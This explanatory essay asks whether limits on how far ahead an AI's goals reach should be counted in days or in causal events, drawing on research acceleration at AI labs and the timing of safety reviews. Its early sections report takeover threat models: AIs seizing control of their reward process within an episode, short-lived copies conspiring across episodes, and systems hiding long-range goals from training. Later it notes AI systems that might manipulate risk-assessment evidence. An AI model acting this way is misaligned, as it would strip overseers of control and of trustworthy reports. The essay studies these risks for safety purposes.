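# AI speed and time limits on AI goals: should a horizon be counted in days or in events?

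## What a time limit on an AI's goals is for, and why faster events could weaken it

A goal's time horizon is how far into the future it gives its holder reason to influence outcomes. The horizon is five minutes for someone who wants a coffee within that time, and decades for someone who wants to leave a fortune to grandchildren. Horizons matter in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because money, computing capacity, access to other people's machines and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal that takes a long time to reach. A capable AI system with a distant goal could therefore have reason to acquire these forms of power, and to resist people who wanted them back, whatever the goal was.

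One proposed remedy is to build systems whose goals cover only a short period. A system that cares only about the next ten minutes seems to have little reason to seek lasting power, since most of the benefit would come later. (Here, "cares about" means that an outcome affects which actions the system chooses, and doesn't imply feelings.) The extreme case is a myopic system, which gives no weight to anything that happens after its current step or its current episode, the stretch of activity over which developers score a system in training.

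The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argued that a restriction of this kind would sacrifice little of AI's usefulness. They contrast software developers, architects and artists, whose work others can judge on its merits, with the leaders of companies and countries, whose strategies nobody can judge with confidence until they have been carried out. They expect AI to be useful mostly for the first kind of work, and they think people equipped with short-range AI tools could compete with an AI that plans for the long run. They accept that short-range systems can still do harm, but argue that a system with only short-term goals cannot have the goal of taking over the world.

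A time limit should confine an AI by keeping its goal's causal footprint small. The causal footprint is the part of the world that the goal gives the AI reason to influence. Such limits are usually written as wall-clock horizons, which are measured in ordinary time, such as ten minutes or thirty days. The footprint depends on motive, so it can differ a good deal from the AI's actual effects. A time limit therefore doesn't protect against carelessness. A system with a ten-minute horizon could delete a company's only backup in the ninth minute and cause damage that lasts for years, even though it has no interest in those later effects.

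"Time horizon" also has a different meaning in AI. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses it for the amount of human working time that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, reports that this figure had risen to about sixteen hours by May 2026, and notes that the measure is based on behaviour on benchmark tasks and involves no definition of a goal. A system with a METR time horizon of sixteen hours might have goals that reach ten minutes or ten years ahead.

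### How training sets a horizon

Developers try to give a large AI model a horizon through training, rather than coding it in like a timeout in a program. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a scoring process returns a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Even if the reward depends only on the ten minutes after an action, the resulting system won't necessarily look ten minutes ahead.

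The philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns against that conclusion in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, where he distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit the designers had in mind, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If a training run began on 1 January 2023 and finished on 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because no adjustment to the model could have depended on anything later. It may be far shorter, and finding its length requires a close look at the training process and probably experiments.

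The designers' idea of an episode can be wrong, so a time limit they believe they have imposed may not hold. Carlsmith describes a test in which each day is an episode, and each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that cares only about its own day should take the point. Krueger and colleagues ran this test in 2020 with simple learning agents. Agents trained with policy gradients, a common family of algorithms, learned to take the point. With another algorithm, Q-learning, the one-day limit failed for some agents, which learned to give even though the designers had set the algorithm to ignore all reward from later days. Of the five agents whose results Carlsmith reprints, two gave almost 90% of the time. This is probably because Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. An agent that gave regularly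 often received points given the day before, and the average credited those points to the current day's giving.

Even a correctly measured episode determines only what training directly pushes for. Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. Carlsmith points out that the model could learn the goal "as many coins as possible, ever", because that goal may do just as well within the ten minutes, so the scoring would not remove it. Similarly, evolution has never selected anyone for effects a trillion years away, yet some people care about them. How often training would go wrong in this way is guesswork. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) covers the narrower case of AIs that want reward for its own sake. It puts 55% on systems that want reward only for the current episode and 45% on systems that also want it for later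 ones. The 45% includes 25 percentage points for systems that would hide this to protect their goals from further training.

A time limit can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to speed. Even if it works, and a system gives no weight to anything after its deadline, the length of the limit matters. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that developers would probably run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". By default, he expects this to produce a model that grabs whatever gets it a high score by the end of the week, rather than one that wants to take over the world, though he allows that the training might generalise to longer-range goals. Carlsmith writes elsewhere in the 2023 report that a system that wanted reward and had trained on month-long episodes would have an incentive to support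 any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would bring it reward within the month. How worrying that is depends on how much can happen in a month.

### The argument from speed

AI could change how much can happen in a month. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. How far a goal with a deadline reaches into the world depends on how many causal steps fit in before the deadline.
2. AI increases the number of causal steps that fit into a day.
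3. So a deadline fixed in minutes or days confines a goal less as AI speeds events up.

No single source sets out the whole argument, but Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) comes closest. It lists what would have to be true for an AI to have good reason to attempt a takeover. One condition is an "adequate temporal horizon", meaning that the AI must care about outcomes far enough ahead for the plan to succeed and the new power to be useful. An AI that has to fetch a coffee within five minutes gains nothing by attempting a takeover it can't complete in that time. Carlsmith adds that the horizon an AI would need depends on how fast it could take over and use the power, which is the argument from speed applied to one extreme outcome. Carlsmith also expects many takeover plans to need a fair amount of patience, and considers the case for long horizons a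 weak point in the classic arguments about AI risk.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if their goals are bad, makes a similar point but measures the length of an episode, as a reward-motivated AI sees it, in actions. An AI that gets its reward after building a single training environment is unlikely to be able to disempower anyone before then. If the AI regards its whole deployment as one episode, takeover becomes a much more plausible way to score well. Many short-lived copies might also conspire across episodes, which the essay calls a serious concern. A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), repeats that taking over in a small number of actions is hard, and separately describes many of these systems as "myopic in calendar-time", meaning that they do not care what happens years from now.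 Measuring in actions and measuring in years lead to the same conclusion as long as the number of actions per year stays constant, but to different conclusions when it rises.

Reinforcement learning, as it happens, already has a place for a horizon counted in steps. The return that reinforces an action at step t is the sum of the rewards that follow, each discounted a little more than the one before:

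G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 460 steps away for about 1%. If the system takes one step a day, it looks some months ahead. At one step a second, the same γ covers a few minutes. So faster steps shorten this kind of horizon in ordinary time, whereas they fit more events into a fixed week. But developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of the episode. As Redwood Research notes, the return at every step then equals that final reward, and no step counts for less than another. Also, γ counts only the system's own steps, and a thousand other agents may act on the world while it takes one.

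The claim that AI makes things faster is easier to support, up to a point. METR says that when AIs solve a task they are usually much faster than people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight running hours each, for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than people's total working time. But researchers there often run several agents at once, so the figure is better evidence that more happens per day than that each step follows the last more quickly. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours also involved at least one human intervention, and OpenAI expects the least automatable work to become the bottleneck. A sequence of steps takes at least as long as its slowest step, so AI adds far fewer steps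 per day where a plan depends on a committee, a cell culture or a container ship than where programs interact with other programs.

The claim that a goal's reach depends on the number of steps is open to doubt, because a goal gives a system reason to influence only what it can to some degree foresee. Barak and Edelman argue that real systems with many interacting agents are chaotic, and that past some point even a very capable planner predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. If that point arrives after a certain number of interactions rather than days, a faster world would have a shorter foreseeable future, and a system with a thirty-day limit might be able to plan usefully for only the first few days. The extra steps would lie inside the horizon but give the system no extra reason to act. This seems right about elaborate schemes but is less reassuring about crude ones, since it takes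 little foresight to see that a stolen password will open an account an hour from now.

The argument about horizons is related to a better-known one about speed. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) starts from the stopping distance of a car, which includes the distance the car covers before the driver reacts. If AI makes important events happen fast enough, people may have no time to notice problems and respond. This argument is about the people who oversee AI, and it would hold for systems with any goals or none. But one of the replies that AI Impacts lists also applies to horizons, namely that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. If defenders react within seconds, a grab for power is less likely to bring a benefit before the deadline, which restores some of the confinement that faster events removed.

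### Events, depth and outside changes

"Causal steps" has been doing a lot of work without a definition. Take an event to be any change that can cause further changes, such as a message, a trade, a decision or an edit to a file. There are then at least three different things that AI might increase:

- **Event count** is the total number of events in a period, whether or not they are connected.
- **Causal depth** is the length of the longest chain in the period in which each event helps cause the next.
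- **Outside changes** are events that alter something beyond the AI system's own workspace and that resetting the system does not undo.

They vary independently, as three ten-minute stretches of activity show.

| What happens | Event count | Causal depth | Outside changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies of a program each do one calculation, and none reads another's result | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Two programs play an 80-move chess game on an isolated machine | 80 | 80 | 0 |
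| An assistant places one order with a real supplier | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Depth is the hardest of these to determine, because it requires knowing which events could have led to which. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) provides a tool for this. It considers processes, such as programs or whole computers, that communicate by exchanging messages. Because real clocks are never perfectly accurate, the paper defines "happened before" without using them. Within a single process, an earlier event happened before a later one. The sending of a message happened before its receipt. If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

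The "happened before" relation, written a → b, means that a could have affected b. If neither a → b nor b → a holds, the two events are concurrent, and neither can have affected the other, even if a clock shows that one occurred an hour earlier. For example, if a purchasing agent sends an order to a supplier's agent, which then books a truck, the order happened before the booking. If a weather service updates its forecast between the two and exchanges no messages with either agent, the update is concurrent with both the order and the booking.

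The longest chain of arrows in a period gives an upper limit on causal depth, because Lamport's relation marks possible influence. It orders two events in the same process even if the earlier one made no difference to the later. Lamport also showed how to track this order with a counter in each process. The counter goes up between events, every message carries the sender's current number, and a receiver moves its own counter past the number on the message. If all the counters start at zero and advance by the smallest amount these rules permit, the number on an event is the length of the longest chain that ends there. This is an event clock, which measures duration but advances with events instead of seconds, and it takes almost no computing resources to run.

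A logical clock has drawbacks as a basis for a deadline. A person who reads a message and then telephones a colleague passes on no counter, so the chain can't be traced once it leaves the machines. Lamport's definition also uses only the messages that processes actually send, while a goal gives the system reasons that concern messages it could send. A low count in last week's log therefore doesn't show that the goal had a short reach. Lamport also observes that the idea of a failed process makes sense only in physical time. If events stop arriving, an event clock stops too, and a deadline of a thousand events may never come.

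### A day of messages

A fixed time limit allows longer chains of events when each response is faster. Suppose someone sends a message and each recipient takes four hours to respond. In one day, the longest possible chain has 24 ÷ 4 = 6 links. AI agents that respond in one minute can form a chain of 24 × 60 = 1,440 links in the same day. If the horizon is H and each response takes a time r, a chain can have at most H ÷ r links. Cutting r from four hours to one minute therefore multiplies the possible depth by 240, even though the limit is still one day.

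The exact depth depends on what counts as an event. Lamport notes that one event could be the running of a whole subprogram or of a single machine instruction. Counting the receipt of a message separately from the reply would give 12 and 2,880 for the two chains. The ratio between them would stay the same, but a rule such as "no more than six links" means little until someone defines the unit.

Now suppose each message prompts two more. The number of messages that follow from the original after D links is

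2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2ᴰ = 2ᴰ⁺¹ − 2,

which for 6 links is 126. At a reply every four hours, that is the whole day's growth. The one-minute agents get there in six minutes, and by the thirty-second minute the formula gives about 8.6 billion messages, more than one for every person alive. Growth stops only when there is no one left to reach. If the network holds 10,000 agents, and each message goes to an agent that has not yet had one, it runs out of new recipients in the thirteenth minute. A limit of one day thus holds the slow version to a little over 1% of a network that size and does not hold the fast version at all. The remaining 1,427 links add nothing to the number of agents reached, so once the network is full, depth stops being a guide to reach.

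The result depends on the assumption that each message prompts two more. If each prompts 0.9 of a message on average, six links yield about 4.2 further messages and 1,440 links yield 9. At half a message each, the total is about 1 in either case. Speed therefore matters much more when activity keeps growing than when it dies out. The premise about causal steps doesn't cover this difference, so someone has to find out which case applies to each kind of activity.

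To keep the depth at 6 when replies take a minute, the designers would have to cut the limit from a day to six minutes. They would have to cut it again whenever the agents got faster, and a six-minute limit would rule out any task in which the system must wait for a person to answer an email. A cap of six links would avoid both problems if someone could count the links. Developers already cap some agents by steps or by tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), and one proposed design limits the system's goals to what happens before a sealed room is opened, whenever that is.

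We can't tell from any of these numbers whether anything lasting has happened. All 126 messages might pass between agents on a test server that a developer wipes at the end of the day, changing nothing outside it, or the third might trigger a payment to a stranger. Research, war, trading, pricing, communication and software security differ in how fast events can follow one another, whether activity leads to more activity, and how much of it can be undone. For each field, we need to ask which of these quantities, if any, a limit should count.

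## Research: a century of progress in a decade, and safety reviews scheduled by progress

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates how advanced AI might change the pace of research by imagining the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in 1962, lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

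The Manhattan Project took about three years. An AI system in 1942 whose goal covered only the next six months would have had no reason to start it for the sake of the bomb, which would have arrived far too late to matter to that goal. On the compressed timetable, the same system with the same limit could complete the project and still have three months to use the bomb.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade once it can do the work of human researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing hardware available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the number of AI "researchers" the world could run grows about 25-fold a year. While AI does only a tiny share of research, this growth hardly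 affects the total. But if AI did as much research as people do, and the trends held, total research effort would grow about 13-fold over the following year.

Thirteen times the effort wouldn't bring thirteen times the discoveries, because research also needs things that nobody can get by thinking faster.

### The parts that stay slow

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every process in the world sped up tenfold, history would take the same course, only sooner. They worry about the processes that keep their old speed while everything else accelerates. People would still need time to think, argue and learn, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. So they offer a second thought experiment, in which the century's technology arrives on its real dates but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis negotiations,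 later wrote that he believed the Americans would have taken a different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. The agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, however fast the science moves, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this as one possible reason for the delay.

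A thirty-day limit on an AI's goal is also a fixed schedule. Even in the harmless case, where everything else speeds up tenfold together, ten times as much would happen in those thirty days as before unless someone rewrote the limit.

A short formula shows how much a slow part matters. Take a research step that used to last one unit of time. A share f of it can't go any faster, and the rest now runs s times faster. The step then takes f + (1 − f)/s, so

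overall gain = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors. If a tenth of a step runs at its old speed (f = 0.1) and the rest runs 100 times faster (s = 100), the step takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its old time, which makes it about 9 times faster. Even if the rest took no time, the speedup could not exceed 1/f, or 10.

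| Share that can't speed up (f) | Gain when the rest runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the biggest gains in fields that researchers can advance by pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and high-energy particle physics. A mathematical proof has a very small f if one program can check each line as soon as another writes it. A trial in which patients take a drug for a year has a large f, because analysis can't shorten the year.

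The same time limit can loosen a great deal in one field and hardly at all in another. If a research step takes a week, thirty days hold about four steps. If f is the share of that week that can't be sped up, and the rest goes 100 times faster, thirty days hold about 215 steps when f is 0.01 but fewer than five when f is 0.9.

The value of f can change. A chemist who trusts a simulation can skip an experiment, and lawmakers can shorten a notice period. A drug company could also run fifty trials at once. That would raise the event count fiftyfold, but each trial would still take a year, so a one-year limit would allow no more causal depth than before.

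### How fast AI research moved in 2026

AI research is a good place to test this because much of it consists of writing and running software. One indirect measure is the METR time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. That is roughly twice as fast as the trend METR (2026) had found for 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled about every seven months. But the horizon measures only the output of AI research, so it can't show whether the extra speed came from AI doing the research or from companies spending more on computing.

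Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI has improved fastest in coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. As long as people still have to make such choices, their thinking time belongs in f.

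More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It gave METR's researchers about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, and let them interview staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's researchers would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone had raised the pace of progress about 1.7-fold.

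The public can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One published measure is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines scores from many AI benchmarks.

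Even so, the estimate was higher than most forecasters had expected. Lifland and colleagues had updated their published forecasts of AI progress less than three months before, and even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. They now expect that in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down, some company will have AI researchers it would rather keep than its entire human research staff.

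At a doubled pace, a system's thirty-day limit covers as much AI progress as sixty days used to. Under METR's range, the equivalent is anywhere from 39 to 90 days. This does loosen the limit, but by far less than the 240-fold gain in the example of agents that answer messages in a minute instead of four hours.

### Will experiments hold it back?

Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, but the company's progress has only doubled. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how both figures could be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

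A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on algorithms that make better use of that power. Suppose, using numbers from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast.

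Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour, and it also takes computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two matter equally, so that

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments).

If computing for experiments stays the same, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The requirement grows as researchers use up the easier ideas, so Cotra guesses that Anthropic's staff are now getting about ten times as much done. The staff's own estimate is similar, though Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic.

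Cotra compares the speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to giving each one a team of ten, because large teams waste so much effort that hiring could probably not have sped up the research this much. On this view, the gain is mostly in causal depth, with each finding feeding into the next one sooner. That would make it the kind of speed-up that matters most for a time limit. But the tenfold figure comes from a simple model of research, not from measuring the time between one step and the next.

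Sceptics argue that experiments will become a bottleneck. A researcher with ten times as many ideas still has to wait for computer time to test them, so beyond some point extra thinking adds little. If work that runs ten times faster has doubled overall progress, Amdahl's law implies that f is about 0.44. Overall progress could then never exceed 2.25 times its old rate, and work that ran a hundred times faster would bring little further gain. Under Cotra's square-root rule, labour a hundred times as productive makes discovery ten times as fast. If training compute kept growing as before and contributed half of normal progress, overall progress would run at about 5.5 times its old rate. Both models fit a doubling today, so we can't tell from the doubling alone which is right. That depends on how far researchers can replace experiments with thought, for example by designing smaller tests or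 predicting which ideas will fail.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling refutes the strongest bottleneck views, which some economists have endorsed, because extra labour has already sped up progress a good deal. The doubling doesn't rule out the milder view that computing becomes a constraint later, which Davidson always found more plausible. Davidson adds that some better algorithms may emerge only at larger scales, so progress could slow if training runs stopped growing. Most of METR's reply to this worry is hidden. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among the main conclusions that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

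It's also unclear whether AI caused the acceleration. Before METR published its assessment, Todd considered two other explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have put an unusually large amount of computing into one generation of models, a jump it couldn't keep repeating. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration goes against both explanations, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers, and cautioned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

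### Safety reviews timed by progress

If AI research speeds up while people don't, safety reviews could easily fall behind. A company that reviews its models every six months will find more and more change at each review. Anthropic's policy originally dealt with this by tying its tests partly to how much its models had changed. That rule limits change between reviews and doesn't limit what an AI cares about, but it involves the same choice between days and events that designers of an AI's time horizon face.

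The clock counted effective compute, which combines growth in computing and gains from algorithms into one number. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines its growth between an older model and a newer one as how much more computing a team would have needed to match the newer model with the algorithms available when the older one came out. The definition allows the team about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the computing, and its algorithms needed half as much computing for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

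The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, scheduled model tests by both compute growth and calendar time. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the rule that the company would test its models after every fourfold jump in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and better tools, which can make a model more capable without a new large training run.

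In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold multiple but lengthened the other interval to six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. It said the three-month schedule had pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of more thorough ones and better methods. The essay's author called the new version weaker because the company promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update disputed this in a reply. The policy's changelog lists two revisions in 2025, and neither entry mentions the schedule.

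Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. According to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company said two years of experience had revealed growing uncertainty about when AI systems cross dangerous thresholds. The new policy introduced Risk Reports, which cover the dangers of all Anthropic's main models together, and the version in force since July 2026 requires one every three to six months. Its timing rules no longer contain the fourfold multiple. Instead, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those models did. Events therefore still trigger some analyses, but Anthropic now identifies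 those events by judgment instead of a fixed multiple.

The table shows the downside of the change at different rates of progress. The middle and bottom rows use Anthropic's examples of a normal year and of doubled progress. The top row uses the slower average that MacAskill and Moorhouse projected in 2025 for the coming decade, as computing and algorithms approach their limits.

| Growth in effective compute | Gain in 3 months | Gain in 6 months | Time to a fourfold gain |
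|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 10 months |
| 9-fold a year | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 81-fold a year | 3-fold | 9-fold | 3.8 months |

At the normal pace, a six-month deadline arrives before the fourfold jump, so the event clock hardly matters. At twice that pace, the fourfold jump comes first, after less than four months, and a company that relies on the six-month deadline alone would miss a ninefold gain between reviews. If progress slows, the six-month deadline comes first again, so a review still happens even though the event clock may never run out. Requiring a review when either clock runs out therefore works at any speed, provided that someone can tell when the event clock has run out.

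Effective compute is hard to measure because it depends on what a team could have achieved with older algorithms. A company knows how much computing it has bought, but it can only estimate how much better algorithms have added. Anthropic's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research has the same difficulty, because the company counts it as crossed when it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its July 2026 changes, Anthropic acknowledged that this threshold had been hard to pin down.

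In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out, however, that Anthropic's assessment of its newest released model, dated one day before the investor statement,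 had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

The event might have happened by mid-July or as late as November. Because nobody can date it to within four months, it is a poor basis for a deadline of three to six months.

External review adds further delay. The policy asks external reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, and METR's November review came out 113 days after the date the Risk Report covered. At the doubled pace in the table, effective compute would have grown about 3.9-fold in that time, almost enough to trigger a new round of tests under the 2023 rule. Reviewers can use AI to read faster, but they also need to interview people, negotiate over confidential material and make up their minds, which adds to f. Doing the work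 sooner also doesn't help if it is thin. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

When a company can't speed up its reviews, it can slow down what is being reviewed. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause slows the spread of new models to customers but doesn't in itself stop research inside the company. The rule that calls for a new analysis on public release will apply less often. The matching rule for internal models will matter more, and it depends on the company's own judgment of how dangerous those models are.

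Who decides when a limit has been reached will matter even more if AI does most of the research. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might by then produce much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and might be capable of manipulating the evidence. A limit counted in months would avoid this problem because people can check the date without AI, whereas a limit set by research progress could depend on estimates from the systems it is meant to restrain.

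## Decisions about war: does faster thinking bring more upheavals per year?

Thinking is a large part of what researchers do, so faster thinking speeds up research. It would less obviously bring more wars and revolutions, which also depend on armies, harvests and the nerve of particular leaders. This matters for time limits because upheavals give an AI chances to gain lasting power. An AI whose goals are limited to thirty days would have more of those chances within that time if upheavals came more often, but not if only its own thinking sped up.

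An online debate among AI researchers began with a forecast that put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 10% in the next fifty years, and perhaps much higher in the very long run. The other side objected to measuring this in calendar years. If AI starts improving extremely fast within about thirty years, and nobody slows it down much, those fifty years might hold as much history as several thousand years did in the past, so the forecast's "near term" would already include the very long run. To fit 4,000 years of history into the twenty years after such a take-off, events would have to move about 200 times as fast as they used to.

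### Upheavals in digital time

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suppose that wars, revolutions and seizures of property keep happening at their usual intervals, but measured in the faster time of minds that run on computers. A person would then have to survive an implausibly large number of upheavals to live a normal human lifespan. Bostrom and Shulman infer that human security would require an exceptionally stable peace and equally stable economic protections.

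Suppose a country used to have one major upheaval every fifty years, and its affairs now run 1,000 times faster. It would have twenty upheavals a year, and someone who lived to eighty would see 1,600.

The figure of 1,000 comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of "ems", software copies of particular human brains. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed and experience careers of perhaps a century. The whole em era might last only a year or two of ordinary time.

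The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, but Hanson suggests in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that an em economy might double every month. He expects ems to run fast enough to fit a whole career into one doubling, so that what they learn when young stays useful until they retire. Fitting a hundred-year career into one month would mean running at 1,200 times human speed. Ten doublings would take ten months and contain at least ten centuries of em experience, which leaves plenty of time for cultural and social change.

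In the book, Hanson expects ems to protect the property of ordinary humans only while em civilisation remains stable. Stability would be hard to promise over tens of thousands of em years, which a human would experience as a few decades. Most ems would be copies that last only a few hours, so the society could change enormously without most of its members living to see it. Similarly, giving each AI copy a short life does little to slow change in the world the copies share.

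The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch goes much further. In *Slow Motion Videos as AI Risk Intuition Pumps* (2022), Critch recommends showing people slow-motion film of a crowd to convey how humans would look to a far faster mind. Critch then asks anyone who imagines a year going well for humanity to add AI systems all over the world that decide and act 10 million times faster than people, so that the year would last 10 million years for them.

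All of these arguments assume that upheavals keep pace with thought. Bostrom and Shulman state it openly as an "if".

### The case for counting in calendar years

The defenders of the original forecast considered three reasons AI might bring more upheavals per year: AIs might think faster than people, the economy might grow faster, or the world might make more good decisions each year.

They considered speed of thought the wrong thing to measure. If a society had as many people as ours, and everyone in it thought 100 times faster but made only one decision every hundred years, it would probably have fewer wars than we do, because most of the time nobody would be deciding anything.

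They also doubted that AIs would think so much faster. Developers can often improve a model's answers by making the model larger and slower. GPT-4, for example, produced text more slowly than GPT-3.5, but many people preferred it. The defenders guessed that for the most important decisions, such as those of a chief executive, people would keep giving up speed for quality until AIs worked at between 1 and 100 times human speed. For some of the most important tasks, an AI might think more slowly than a person.

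Growth and good decisions had both already increased enormously, largely because the population had grown. The defenders argued that if either one caused wars, wars should have become much more frequent, and as far as they knew, that hadn't happened. They called this evidence highly tentative.

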